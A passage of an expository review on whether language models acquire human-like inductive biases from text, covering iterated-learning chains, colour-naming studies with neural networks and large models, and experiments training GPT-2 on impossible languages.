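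In a third task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Its chains drifted towards coins that always land heads or always land tails, as human chains do. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model could produce this result without expecting biased coins. Suppose it simply repeats the proportion it saw, so that three heads out of ten lead to a prediction of 30 out of 100. Its chains will then drift to all heads or all tails, just as one of two names disappears when learners copy frequencies. On average the number of heads stays the same from round to round, so

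share of chains that end with all heads = heads at the start / 10

or 30% in this case. A chain of samplers eventually forgets where it started, so Cui and Yu suggest running chains from different starting points and checking whether they end up in the same place.

Cui and Yu tried this on six models released in 2024. GPT-4o mini's chains depended on the starting point, almost exactly as the formula predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed the test, but their priors differed from the human prior. The two Claude models favoured fair coins, and Llama favoured coins that rarely land heads. The other two models drifted to one extreme, apparently because they avoided predicting the opposite one. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, but its match with people on coins is now doubtful. The lifespan results held up, as all six models converged to similar answers from any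 starting point.

Zhu and Griffiths say it remains unclear how models learn such priors from text. Their method has since been used to test whether models share a human bias in naming colours, a domain with much richer human data.

### A prior in the wording of rules

Ellis found a different sign that text contains a human prior. In the number game, a program proposed rules in English, such as "powers of two", and weighed each by Bayes' rule. The prior for each rule was the probability that a small language model gave to its wording.

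Suppose the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 are drawn at random from a hidden set of numbers up to 100. There are seven powers of two and fifty even numbers in that range, so these examples are (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". But they are about nine times as probable under the rule "2, 8, 16 or 64" as under "powers of two", because that set has only four members. Since the examples fit this arbitrary rule best, only a prior can explain why people reject it.

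The language model's prior gave a decent fit to people's judgements. Rules written in Python fitted much worse, even after Ellis tuned their prior to human answers. A tuned prior over English rules fitted very closely. The way people word things evidently favours some of the rules they find natural. But the human data came from only eight people, and a text-trained model also proposed the candidate rules.

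When Ellis instead asked GPT-4 directly whether each number belonged, its judgements were "decidedly different from humans". The probabilities a model gives to sentences can therefore provide a usable human prior even if the model does not generalise as people do when asked directly.

### Languages that models make

If models share the biases that shaped human languages, chains of models should reshape an invented language as people do. *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) tested this with the language model Llama 3 70B. The model received random names for groups of one to three coloured shapes, and two copies then used the names to tell each other which group they meant.

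Some structure emerged. In the most structured language, names for two of a shape ended in "pepi" and names for three ended in "pitite". But the names distinguished colours much less clearly, so "wipupepi" meant two of one shape in orange, green or blue. As in human chains, the languages became easier to learn when the researchers passed them down through eight generations of the model. They also became longer and more ambiguous. The share of distinct names fell from 71% to 52%, although in human experiments the need to communicate usually prevents such a loss. The researchers suggest that a model with the whole vocabulary in its prompt has little need for names that are easy to remember.

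In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) then had 15 pairs of people and 15 pairs of one person and one model play the same game, and compared the results with those from the pairs of models.

| | Two people | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Names recalled correctly before the game | 10% | 45% |
| Distinct names at the end | 84% | 62% |
| Length of names | Shorter | Longer |
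| Order of the parts in a name | More flexible | More fixed |

Mixed pairs also learned to communicate. They picked the right group 66% of the time in the final round, compared with 80% for human pairs and 25% by chance. Their languages resembled those of human pairs more than those of model pairs, with shorter and more varied names.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the models were flexible and adapted to strong human preferences. This flexibility is good for communication between people and machines, but it is not evidence of a shared bias. Each new name the person produced replaced the old one in the vocabulary the model learned from, so even a model with no human preferences could continue the human patterns in its prompt. The pairs of models are the better test, and their languages differed from human ones in ways that seem to reflect a different kind of memory.

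### Putting a prior into a network on purpose

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths deliberately gave a neural network a prior that favoured simple formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as "one or more copies of AB".

They drew 25,000 languages from this prior. For each, they copied the network, trained the copy briefly on some strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would have done better. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, because it improves the starting point for learning new languages rather than knowledge of any one language.

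The network then learned 56 new formal languages from few examples, about a tenth as many as an ordinary network needed to do equally well. When both networks learned English from 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children, the specially trained one predicted new sentences only slightly better, but it was usually better at deeply nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

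McCoy and Griffiths also pooled the 25,000 languages and trained a network to predict the next symbol, much as developers train language models on text. This passed on substantially less of the benefit of the prior behind those languages than training designed for the purpose. The result may not carry over to large language models, which have a different design and can learn within a prompt.

Even the deliberate method may not have passed on the intended prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that networks did as well after training on sets of languages that did not favour simplicity as on sets that did. A single language could help as much as 5,000 if it required a useful skill such as counting. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that couldn't develop a counter. They conclude that the training gives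 a network tools, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simple rules.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) add that a prior should keep a learner from overfitting, which means fitting its examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. McCoy and Griffiths' network began to overfit when trained on a new language for longer than they had allowed. Its original score also depended on the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which it had already seen. One test language consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score, but it could tell where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As, while a learner that had found the rule could do so for any number.

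The network generalised well beyond its examples, so the training clearly changed how it learned. But a network can behave as if it has a certain prior when the material is familiar and diverge from that prior when it isn't. Likewise, a text-trained model could generalise like a person in an easy test but not on less familiar material.

### Trillions of words

The amount of text that models need is a reason to doubt that they learn as people do. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, estimate that people learn language from 10 to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions. If a token counts as roughly a word, Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens are at least 150,000 times what a person receives. Models trained on human amounts of text have less impressive linguistic abilities. Inductive biases let a learner manage with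 little data, so Griffiths and colleagues take the models' need for more data as evidence that they lack human-like biases.

But they also argue that pretrained networks can have entirely different biases from untrained ones. After training, a large model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt. The need for trillions of words is compatible with premise 4 because it applies to the network before it has learned anything, whereas premise 4 is about the network after training. Toddlers also go from learning slowly to learning quickly, once their first nouns have taught them what to expect of the next.

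The objection still rules out reading premise 4 as a claim that a model acquires the endowment a child starts with. Any bias a model acquires from text comes too late to help it learn its first language. The model is more like an adult who already has a language and meets a new word. Researchers also debate a separate question, partly through experiments on impossible languages, which is whether an untrained network needs human biases to learn a human language at all.

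A change in a network's bias doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the human one. Griffiths and colleagues also rely partly on networks that researchers had deliberately trained to learn in a certain way. For a model such as GPT-4, it is hard to isolate what text contributed, because an untrained copy can't answer a prompt. Researchers could instead train identical networks on texts that organise new words differently, some by shape and some by function, and test whether each network generalises accordingly. This would be like teaching one group of toddlers that objects are named by shape and another that they are named by use.

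## Colour words: the argument tested in one domain

The influence of text is easier to separate from other influences for colour words than for most vocabulary. Researchers have collected names for the same 330 colours from speakers of more than a hundred languages, chains of students, small neural networks and large language models. They also have a good measure of how different two colours look to people, but no equivalent measure for words like "furniture" or "jealousy".

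### What languages share

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the colour words of 20 languages. They concluded that all languages draw their basic colour words from the same 11 categories and add them in a partly fixed order. Critics objected that the sample was small, that every participant also spoke English, and that the interviews took place around San Francisco. *World Color Survey* (Kay and Cook, 2015) describes the larger survey that followed. From the late 1970s, missionary linguists interviewed an average of 24 speakers for each of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families.

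The survey used 320 coloured chips, covering 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, and ten more that ran from white through grey to black. Fieldworkers showed the chips one at a time in a jumbled order and asked for a short name for each. They then laid out the whole set and asked for the best example of each word.

Languages differ in how many basic colour words they have. English has 11, but most of the surveyed languages have six or fewer. A language with three usually has one for light colours, one for dark colours and one for reddish colours. A language with five often has a single word for green and blue.

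To test whether the similarities were due to chance, Kay and Terry Regier located the centre of every colour category and measured how tightly the centres clustered across languages. They then created 1,000 artificial surveys by rotating each language's categories around the colour circle by a random amount. The real categories clustered more tightly than those in any artificial survey. The difference was modest, however, with the artificial centres on average 1.14 times as spread out as the real ones, according to Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi's *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013). Colour naming therefore follows a tendency with exceptions, as premise 1 predicts.

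Speakers of one language can also differ from each other. According to *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, the average Hadza speaker named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and speakers used about eight different names for each tile. Even so, when a speaker used one word for several tiles, those tiles fell within a single widespread category 74% of the time.

### Simple words and accurate words

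Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, explain these similarities as good compromises between simplicity and accuracy. (This bottleneck is a limit on how much words convey, not the limited sample that each learner hears.) In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener works out which colour the speaker probably meant. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly blurred, because people can't tell very similar shades apart. An efficient vocabulary makes the following score as low as possible:

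F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

- M is the blurred colour in the speaker's mind, W is the word, and U is the actual colour.
- I(M;W) is the vocabulary's complexity, or how many bits of information the word carries about what the speaker has in mind. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.
- I(W;U) is its accuracy, or how many bits the word gives the listener about the actual colour.
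- β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth compared with a bit of complexity.

Suppose there are only 12 shades, arranged in a circle and equally common. The blur means that when a speaker has one shade in mind, the actual colour is equally likely to be that shade or either neighbour. Two-word and six-word vocabularies then compare as follows.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Score if β = 1.5 | Score if β = 2 |
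|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words for six shades each | 1.00 bits | 0.69 bits | −0.04 | −0.39 |
| Six words for two shades each | 2.58 bits | 1.67 bits | 0.08 | −0.75 |

The six-word vocabulary requires 1.58 more bits than the two-word one but gives the listener only 0.97 more, because the blur removes some of the extra precision. So two words are better when β is 1.5, and six when it is 2. If β is 1 or less, no vocabulary beats a single word covering all colours. As β grows without limit, the best vocabulary approaches one with a separate word for each colour.

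For real colours, Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the blur in CIELAB, a system of three coordinates in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. They calculated the limit set by the best possible vocabulary at each value of β and found that all 110 surveyed languages, and American English, came close to it. Changing β alone reproduced much of the variation between languages. For languages left out of the fitting, the average shortfall from the limit was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an older account that measured complexity by counting words.

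The calculation also requires an estimate of how often people need to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred this from the naming data, and they discuss the role of such needs in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018). An efficient vocabulary could therefore reflect what people talk about as well as how they see or learn.

Efficiency also doesn't guarantee that a vocabulary is human-like, so a learner could produce efficient colour words without sharing the human pattern. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies with randomly placed category centres. These tended to be more efficient than real languages of similar complexity, yet 38% of them were unlike any language in the survey.

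### Students who had only to learn

*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013) tested whether learning alone could produce that pattern. The experiment used 30 transmission chains of 13 people each at the University of California, Berkeley. Twenty of the chains began with two to six made-up words assigned to colours at random. Each participant saw six labelled colours for every word in the language, then labelled all 330 colours. A random sample of those labels went to the next person. Participants did not have to communicate with each other.

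The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so forgetting can't explain much of the change in the languages. Most of it came from how people extended words to colours they had not seen labelled.

To compare two vocabularies, Xu and colleagues calculated

VI = H(C) + H(C′) − 2 I(C;C′)

where H(C) and H(C′) measure how uncertain the word for a randomly chosen colour is in each vocabulary, and I(C;C′) measures how much knowing the word in one reveals about the word in the other. The result is zero if both vocabularies group the colours identically. By the fourth participant, the chains' languages were about as close to the surveyed languages as the surveyed languages were to one another.

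Any tidy vocabulary will resemble a real language more than a random vocabulary does. Xu and colleagues therefore rotated the final vocabularies around the colour circle, which kept them equally tidy, and found that the rotated versions matched the survey less well. Since all the participants spoke English, the researchers also asked nine other people to sort the chips using six English colour words. The chains' vocabularies differed more from these English ones than the English ones differed from each other. The participants had therefore not simply relabelled English categories, but English could still have influenced them. Xu and colleagues say that ruling this out would require testing speakers of many different languages.

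This strongly supports premise 1, although the bias involved may have more to do with eyesight than with learning. Baronchelli and colleagues describe simulated speakers whose only human feature was how finely they could distinguish hues in each part of the spectrum. The speakers invented and exchanged words for what they saw, and the vocabularies of different simulated populations clustered about as tightly as those in the survey. Other patterns of eyesight did not always match the survey as well. Individual populations sometimes ended up far from the usual pattern because early accidents became fixed.

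### Networks that never read anything

Carlsson and colleagues looked for the human pattern in neural networks that had no text to learn from. Each generation consisted of a speaker and a listener. The speaker first learned from 300 pairs of colours and names produced by the previous speaker. The two networks then played a game in which the speaker named a colour and the listener picked a chip. Both received a reward of

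exp(−0.001 × d²)

where d is the distance in CIELAB between the chip and the intended colour. A guess 10 units away earned 0.90 and a guess 50 units away earned 0.08. The researchers also ran versions with only the learning or only the game.

| What the networks did | Vocabularies at the end |
|---|---|
| Learned from the previous generation | Often simpler than human ones, and about 6% had one word for everything |
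| Played the game for one generation | Often more complex than human ones |
| Learned and played | Efficient, within the human range of complexity, and fairly similar to real languages |

The human range runs from 0.84 to 2.65 bits, roughly what two to six equally common words with sharp boundaries would carry. The networks that learned and played stayed within this range even when they could use 100 words. When they started with efficient vocabularies unlike those of any human language, they made these vocabularies more human-like. With three words, most of the networks ended up with vocabularies close to those of real languages, although the theoretical optimum is different.

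Ease of learning alone was not enough to explain human colour vocabularies. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik use it to explain why colour categories tend to be convex, meaning any colour between two greens is also green. Carlsson and colleagues made artificial vocabularies that divided the chart into vertical stripes by hue. These vocabularies were highly convex, and networks learned them as well as real ones, but the vocabularies were neither efficient nor similar to human ones.

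So text is not necessary for human-like colour categories. As with quantifiers, a text-trained model that has them may not have acquired them from text. However, Carlsson and colleagues gave their networks information about people. The CIELAB coordinates described how colours look to people, and the frequency of each colour in the game came from an estimate based on human naming data. A model that has only text must get equivalent information from what people write.

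In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) go further and conclude that efficient colour naming does not depend on human biology. They attribute it to the use of separate words, which limits how much a message can convey. But Carlsson and colleagues point out that the networks' vocabularies did not always resemble human ones, so this conclusion applies more to efficiency than to the particular categories people use.

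Learning from human labels doesn't guarantee human categories either. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, trained networks on about 12,400 colour names that people had used in a similar game. When a speaker network then practised with a single listener, its categories became irregular, so that a shade between two greens might not count as green. Practising with several listeners made them more regular. Although the networks had first learned from human colour names, nothing made them keep human categories once success depended on being understood by one partner.

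### The colour circle in word vectors

A text-trained model can't see, so its knowledge of which colours look alike has to come from words. To look for this knowledge in three early text-only models, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the similarity of the models' vectors for 18 common English colour words with distances in CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. When the words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached a rank correlation of about 0.25. At that level, using the vectors to judge which of two pairs of colours looks more alike to people would give the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

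Abdou and colleagues got a more impressive result from a second test, in which they fitted a formula to predict a chip's CIELAB coordinates from its vector. The formula explained more than 70% of the variation beyond what a scrambled control could explain, but simple counts of neighbouring words did almost as well. The vectors also depended on human answers, because each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the names that 51 people had given it. Chips of similar colour tend to receive similar mixtures of names, so their vectors will be similar even if the model contains no information about colour.

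The first test is therefore better evidence. It shows that text contains some information about how colours look and that these models had learned only part of it. The models did better on warm colours than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that people communicate about warm colours more efficiently, which could make the pattern clearer in text.

### Thirty-nine models name the chips

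In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) tested much newer models on English colour words and invented ones. In the first experiment, 39 models named the 330 chips by choosing from 14 English words. The prompt described each chip by its amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 1, so a strong red was 0.74, 0.13, 0.20.

Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally came closer to English. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came very close, but many others did not, even though all the models had learned from enormous amounts of English. A version of Olmo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, divided the colours somewhat like speakers of Mayoruna, one of the languages in the survey.

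Olmo's developers had saved copies of the model during training, so Imel and Zaslavsky could see when its colour naming improved. It changed little over trillions of words of ordinary pretraining, then improved sharply within 1,000 steps of a second stage that included academic writing and instructions with answers. The model may have learned about colours at that point, or it may have learned to answer questions using what it had already learned about them. Because the second explanation is possible, the earlier failures are only weak evidence against premise 3.

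The four best models did much worse when the prompt gave the same chips in CIELAB coordinates. CIELAB represents human colour perception better than red, green and blue (RGB) values do, but programmers and web designers write colours in RGB far more often. The models seem to have learned what RGB values mean, rather than how to find colour categories in any set of coordinates.

Showing the models coloured squares instead of numbers helped some smaller models but did not improve the larger ones. Other studies also find that models with access to images still differ from people. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on images and text agreed well with people about typical colours but less well about others. The choice of language model also affected the names, independently of the part that processes images. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues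 and Cues* (2026) reports that such models usually picked roughly the right colours for words like "banana" and "pumpkin" but did not match people's agreement at a finer level. Some defaulted to the same blue for apples and toads.

### Made-up words for three numbers

A model could do well with English colour words just by having read how people use them. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore repeated Xu and colleagues' experiment with models instead of students, passing a language from one generation to the next through prompts. They tested Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

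The prompt never mentioned colour. It listed sets of three numbers, called them "features", and gave each set a made-up label such as "tovo" or "feglu". The model then labelled all 330 chips one by one, with its ten most recent answers in its context. A random sample of these labels became the examples for the next generation, and each chain ran for up to 13 generations. Chains for languages of two to six words started from the same random examples as the students' chains. Imel and Zaslavsky also added chains with 14 words.

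All four models' vocabularies came close to the efficiency limit after about four generations, and they became more like the surveyed languages. Only Gemini's covered the human range of complexity. One of its chains ended with a five-word vocabulary most similar to that of Jicaque, a language of Honduras. Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended with simpler vocabularies, as did many of Carlsson and colleagues' networks that learned without communicating. For four smaller models, 19 of the 20 chains ended with one word for every colour.

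Being close to the limit is weak evidence by itself, because the simplest possible vocabulary, one word for all colours, lies exactly on it. That vocabulary has zero complexity and zero accuracy, and nothing that simple could be more accurate. Gemini's results are more interesting because its vocabularies stayed efficient without becoming so simple.

The other models' failures may reflect a limited ability to use long prompts more than their biases. With 14 words, the prompt contained 84 examples, and models often could not reproduce labels it included. Chains also collapsed more often when the prompt left out the model's recent answers. All four models have successors, and stronger models might well keep more complex vocabularies.

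### Could Gemini tell that the numbers were colours?

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories and were not merely mimicking their training data. The made-up words rule out the simplest kind of mimicry, since no text pairs "tovo" with a colour. But the numbers were in a format that programmers use for colours, and Gemini had just shown that it could translate them into English colour words. It could have recognised 0.74, 0.13, 0.20 as red and then applied "tovo" to other codes it associated with red.

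Imel and Zaslavsky also ran 14-word chains with a simple program that treated the three numbers as a position in space and gave each chip the label of the nearest example. Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient than the program's and more like human languages. So Gemini must have used something besides the similarity of the numbers, and what it had learned about colours is an obvious candidate.

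The experiment would still have some value if Gemini recognised the codes, because the students could see the colours and a model without eyes needs some substitute. Once it knew the colours, Gemini could have grouped them according to a general preference for efficient categories, which would be a bias, or borrowed the boundaries of English colour words, which would be inherited content. Merging English categories could have produced a plausible three-word language. Xu and colleagues compared their students' languages with English to check for this kind of borrowing. Imel and Zaslavsky compared Gemini's languages with the surveyed languages and the theoretical optimum, which doesn't separate the two possibilities.

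Researchers could test this better by disguising the codes, mixing the three numbers by a fixed rule that keeps every distance between colours the same but makes the format unfamiliar. The nearest-example program would perform the same. If Gemini's languages became less human-like, its success must have depended on recognising colours.

Another of Imel and Zaslavsky's experiments comes close to this. They gave Gemini 64 circles, in eight sizes, each with a line from the centre at one of eight angles. When the prompt described each circle by two numbers, its size and angle, Gemini had difficulty. A general tendency to give similar things the same name should have made two numbers at least as easy as the three used for each colour. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that Gemini's training data probably contained nothing connecting such numbers to how the circles look. If they are right, its success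 with colours depended on what its training data contained about colour codes.

Gemini did better when it saw pictures of the circles. Over several generations, its four made-up words came to cover compact groups that differed in both size and angle. No language has established names for these groups, so Gemini can't have copied them. The result is therefore some evidence of a general preference for orderly categories, though Imel and Zaslavsky did not measure how efficient the groups were. Because Google had trained Gemini on images as well as text, the experiment can't show that the preference came from language.

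## Whether a network must share human biases to learn human languages

A trained model such as Gemini might favor orderly categories because of its training data, or because networks of its kind are biased toward them before training. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by training new networks on impossible languages, which are invented languages with rules that humans supposedly cannot acquire naturally. In a 2023 article in *The New York Times*, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that programs like ChatGPT learn such languages as easily as real ones.

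If they are right, a network's success with English does not depend on how English has adapted to human learners. The network would learn a language suited to entirely different minds equally well. It could still have inherited content, because it learns whatever categories its text expresses. It could also have inherited bias, which would be easier to recognise because a network that starts without a human-like preference and ends up with one must have acquired it in training.

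If networks find real languages easier to learn, then they share some preference with humans before they are trained on any text. That preference should help them learn the content of human text, but it can't count as inherited bias because it didn't come from text. The networks that learned monotone quantifiers easily without any human sentences are an example.

### Turning English into an impossible language

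Linguists disagree about which languages are possible, so Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, chose examples they considered uncontroversial. They made each one by applying a rule to every sentence in a large collection of English text. Most of the rules rearrange tokens, the pieces into which GPT-2, the model they used, splits text. For example, GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf".

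| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| None | He cleans his very messy bookshelf. |
| Reverse all the tokens | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Reverse the tokens after a marker, R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Shuffle each group of three in the same way | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Put odd-numbered tokens first, then even-numbered ones | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
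| Use one fixed order for all sentences of this length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Use a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Put a verb marker, S, four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

In the last language, S replaces the verb ending that goes with a singular subject. A more English-like version puts S right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf." The last language's rule requires counting words, and many linguists hold that no human language has a grammatical rule of this kind.

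Kallini and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each language and compared the models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if 20 tokens were equally likely to come next. Models trained on an impossible language always had higher perplexity than those trained on the matching English-like version. Random order was the hardest, followed by a fixed reordering for each sentence length. Shuffling within groups was easier, especially when the groups were small. The reversed and count-based languages were only slightly harder than English.

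Overall perplexity is not very sensitive to the counting rule, because the rule affects few tokens in a sentence. Kallini and colleagues therefore also tested how well the networks predicted the marker itself. The networks predicted it best when it came straight after the verb, but they also learned to expect it four words later. In each version, they carried information about the subject forward to the point just before the marker. They learned the same solution for the natural rule and the unnatural ones, but learned it sooner for the natural one.

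### Two tests beyond English

Two groups repeated the experiment with other languages and got different results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, found that GPT-2 usually learned real languages more easily, while *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* reports no consistent difference.

| | Yang and colleagues | *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* |
|---|---|---|
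| Languages | 12 | 9 |
| Training text | The same sentences in every language, about 10 million words in English | Wikipedia, 90 million tokens per language |
| Tokens | Words and parts of words | Words separated by spaces |
| Result | Real language easier than its impossible versions, with one exception | Real language easier in 28 of 54 comparisons |

The exception was Italian with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped, which was slightly but not significantly easier than real Italian. Some of the other differences shrank during training, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

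A result of 28 out of 54 is about what coin tosses would give. But the count treats tiny and large differences alike, and some of the rules barely changed the text. In nine of the comparisons, the rule only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence. When the rule swapped every pair of neighbouring tokens, the real version was easier in eight of the nine languages.

The two studies disagree most clearly about full reversal. Reversal made all 12 of Yang and colleagues' languages harder to learn, but in the other study seven of the nine real languages were no easier to learn than their reversed versions. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2's prediction error was about twice as high for reversed text as for natural text, but this result comes from only one training run on each. The effect of reversal may therefore depend on how researchers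 prepare the text and train the network. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* acknowledges that such choices could explain the disagreement, but argues that a real difference in ease of learning should not depend so heavily on them.

Both studies found that perplexity does not separate human languages from impossible ones in general. In the first, GPT-2's perplexity was higher on real Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English shuffled in groups of three. In the second, perplexity was higher for every version of Russian and Italian, real or impossible, than for any version of the other seven languages. But children learn Russian and Italian without special difficulty, so a network's perplexity is at best a rough guide to what suits a human learner.

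### Unlikely languages

Some invented languages go against a common tendency among human languages without being clearly impossible. One such tendency links the order of verb and object to the position of words like "in", which come before the noun in English and after it in Japanese. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) broke five such correlations, one at a time, in both English and Japanese. One version of English, for example, turned "in the house" into "the house in" and left the verbs where they were.

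After training on 100 million words, only one of the ten altered languages had a significantly higher perplexity than the original. But the networks also had to choose between the normal and the altered order, and in all ten cases, those trained on a real language chose its order more reliably over the course of training than those trained on an altered language chose theirs.

This suggests that networks learn common combinations of word orders faster, although they can learn the rare ones too. However, the software that found the phrases to swap made mistakes. When it swapped English verbs with their objects, for example, only about 74% of the swaps were correct. Xu and colleagues accept that these errors made the altered languages less consistent, which could explain some or all of the difference.

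Conversely, altering a language can make it too easy to predict. Yang and colleagues also rearranged noun phrases in four languages into orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". The networks predicted this text at least as well as the original. The rearrangement had removed natural exceptions to the usual order, such as "a beautiful five days". When the networks had to choose between orders, those trained on the rearranged text did worse than those trained on the real languages.

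### Are the hard languages just more complex?

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that the languages networks have difficulty learning are "simply more complex (or random)". If so, this difficulty is not evidence for or against networks sharing a human bias.

They are clearly right about random order. The nine tokens of the bookshelf sentence can appear in 362,880 orders. Even a perfect learner who knew which nine tokens were coming would still face an average of about two bits of uncertainty per token about their order.

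They also make a good case about the languages with a fixed token order for each sentence length. These have a rule, but it amounts to one arbitrary language for sentences of five tokens, another for six, and so on. Almost any learner would find that harder than a single order.

But complexity in this sense does not explain all the results. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving the odd-numbered tokens ahead of the even-numbered ones raised GPT-2's perplexity by 30%, while reversing the whole sentence raised it by only 1%. The first rule is nearly as simple as the second, and neither adds randomness, because both are fully reversible.

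The two rules differ in what they do to neighbouring words. Human languages tend to keep words that help predict each other close together, a property called information locality. Reversal keeps neighbours together, while sorting tokens into odd and even separates them. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measure this property with *m*-local entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next token for someone who remembers only the previous *m* − 1 tokens:

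H = − Σ P(c) Σ P(y | c) log₂ P(y | c)

Here c stands for the remembered tokens and y for the next one. The first sum covers every possible c and the second every possible y, including the end of the sentence.

Suppose every sentence in a tiny language consists of two phrases, each equally likely to be "bread butter" or "salt pepper". In "bread butter salt pepper", someone who remembers only the last word can always predict "butter" after "bread". If the odd-numbered words come first, the sentence becomes "bread salt butter pepper", and the word that predicts "butter" is two places back. For someone who remembers only one word, the average uncertainty rises from 0.75 bits to 1.75 bits. Someone who remembers the whole sentence faces no extra uncertainty, because there are still four equally likely sentences.

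Someya and colleagues made 124 versions of a collection of English news text. Each version can be converted back to the original, and all are equally unpredictable overall. The table gives the local entropy of some versions for a reader who remembers three tokens.

| Version | Local entropy |
|---|---|
| Original English | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 2.98 |
| Shuffled in groups of three | 3.68 |
| Odd-numbered tokens first | 3.74 |
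| Shuffled in groups of seven | 4.03 |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | 4.60 |

They then trained two kinds of network on each version: transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time. Local entropy explained about 92% of the variation in prediction error in both kinds of network. This figure mostly reflects shuffling, since 120 of the 124 versions were shuffled within groups or by sentence length. But Someya and colleagues found the same tendency in 225 artificial languages generated by random machines, after they subtracted the uncertainty that no learner could avoid.

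Poor locality makes a language harder only for a learner who relies on nearby words. A learner who used every part of the sentence equally well would have no more trouble with the rearranged text than with the original. So even if Bowers and Mitchell replied that poor locality is just another kind of complexity, a preference for languages that are predictable from nearby words would still be an inductive bias, though a very general one.

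People plausibly share the bias toward locality, because they process sentences as they hear them and have limited memory for earlier words. These constraints may have shaped languages through everyday use as well as learning. But reversed English has almost the same local entropy as English, so if people cannot naturally acquire the reversed version, they must have some bias besides locality that these networks lack.

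### What an easy impossible language proves

Bowers and Mitchell take Chomsky's Universal Grammar to explain both why languages share so much structure and why infants learn them so quickly. They give most weight to the finding that networks learn some impossible languages almost as well as English, and they add that networks need far more text than a child does. They conclude that these results falsify language models as models of human language learning, and argue that the impossible languages that networks learn poorly don't count in the networks' favour, because any learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others.

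Futrell and Mahowald, who also coauthored Kallini and colleagues' study, dispute both Bowers and Mitchell's facts and the standard they apply. Bowers and Mitchell say that study found two impossible languages harder to learn than English, but it found that all the impossible languages it tested were harder. Several were only slightly harder, so this correction does not settle the argument.

Their objection to the standard is stronger. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as real Italian. If learning an impossible language disqualifies a network as a model of human learners, it would seem to disqualify humans too. Supporters of innate grammar cite the same experiment as evidence that people use different brain regions for possible and impossible languages. People might also solve a few artificial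 rules as puzzles, so their success doesn't show that an infant could acquire a whole language built on such rules. The disagreement is therefore partly about how a learner succeeds, which perplexity can't measure.

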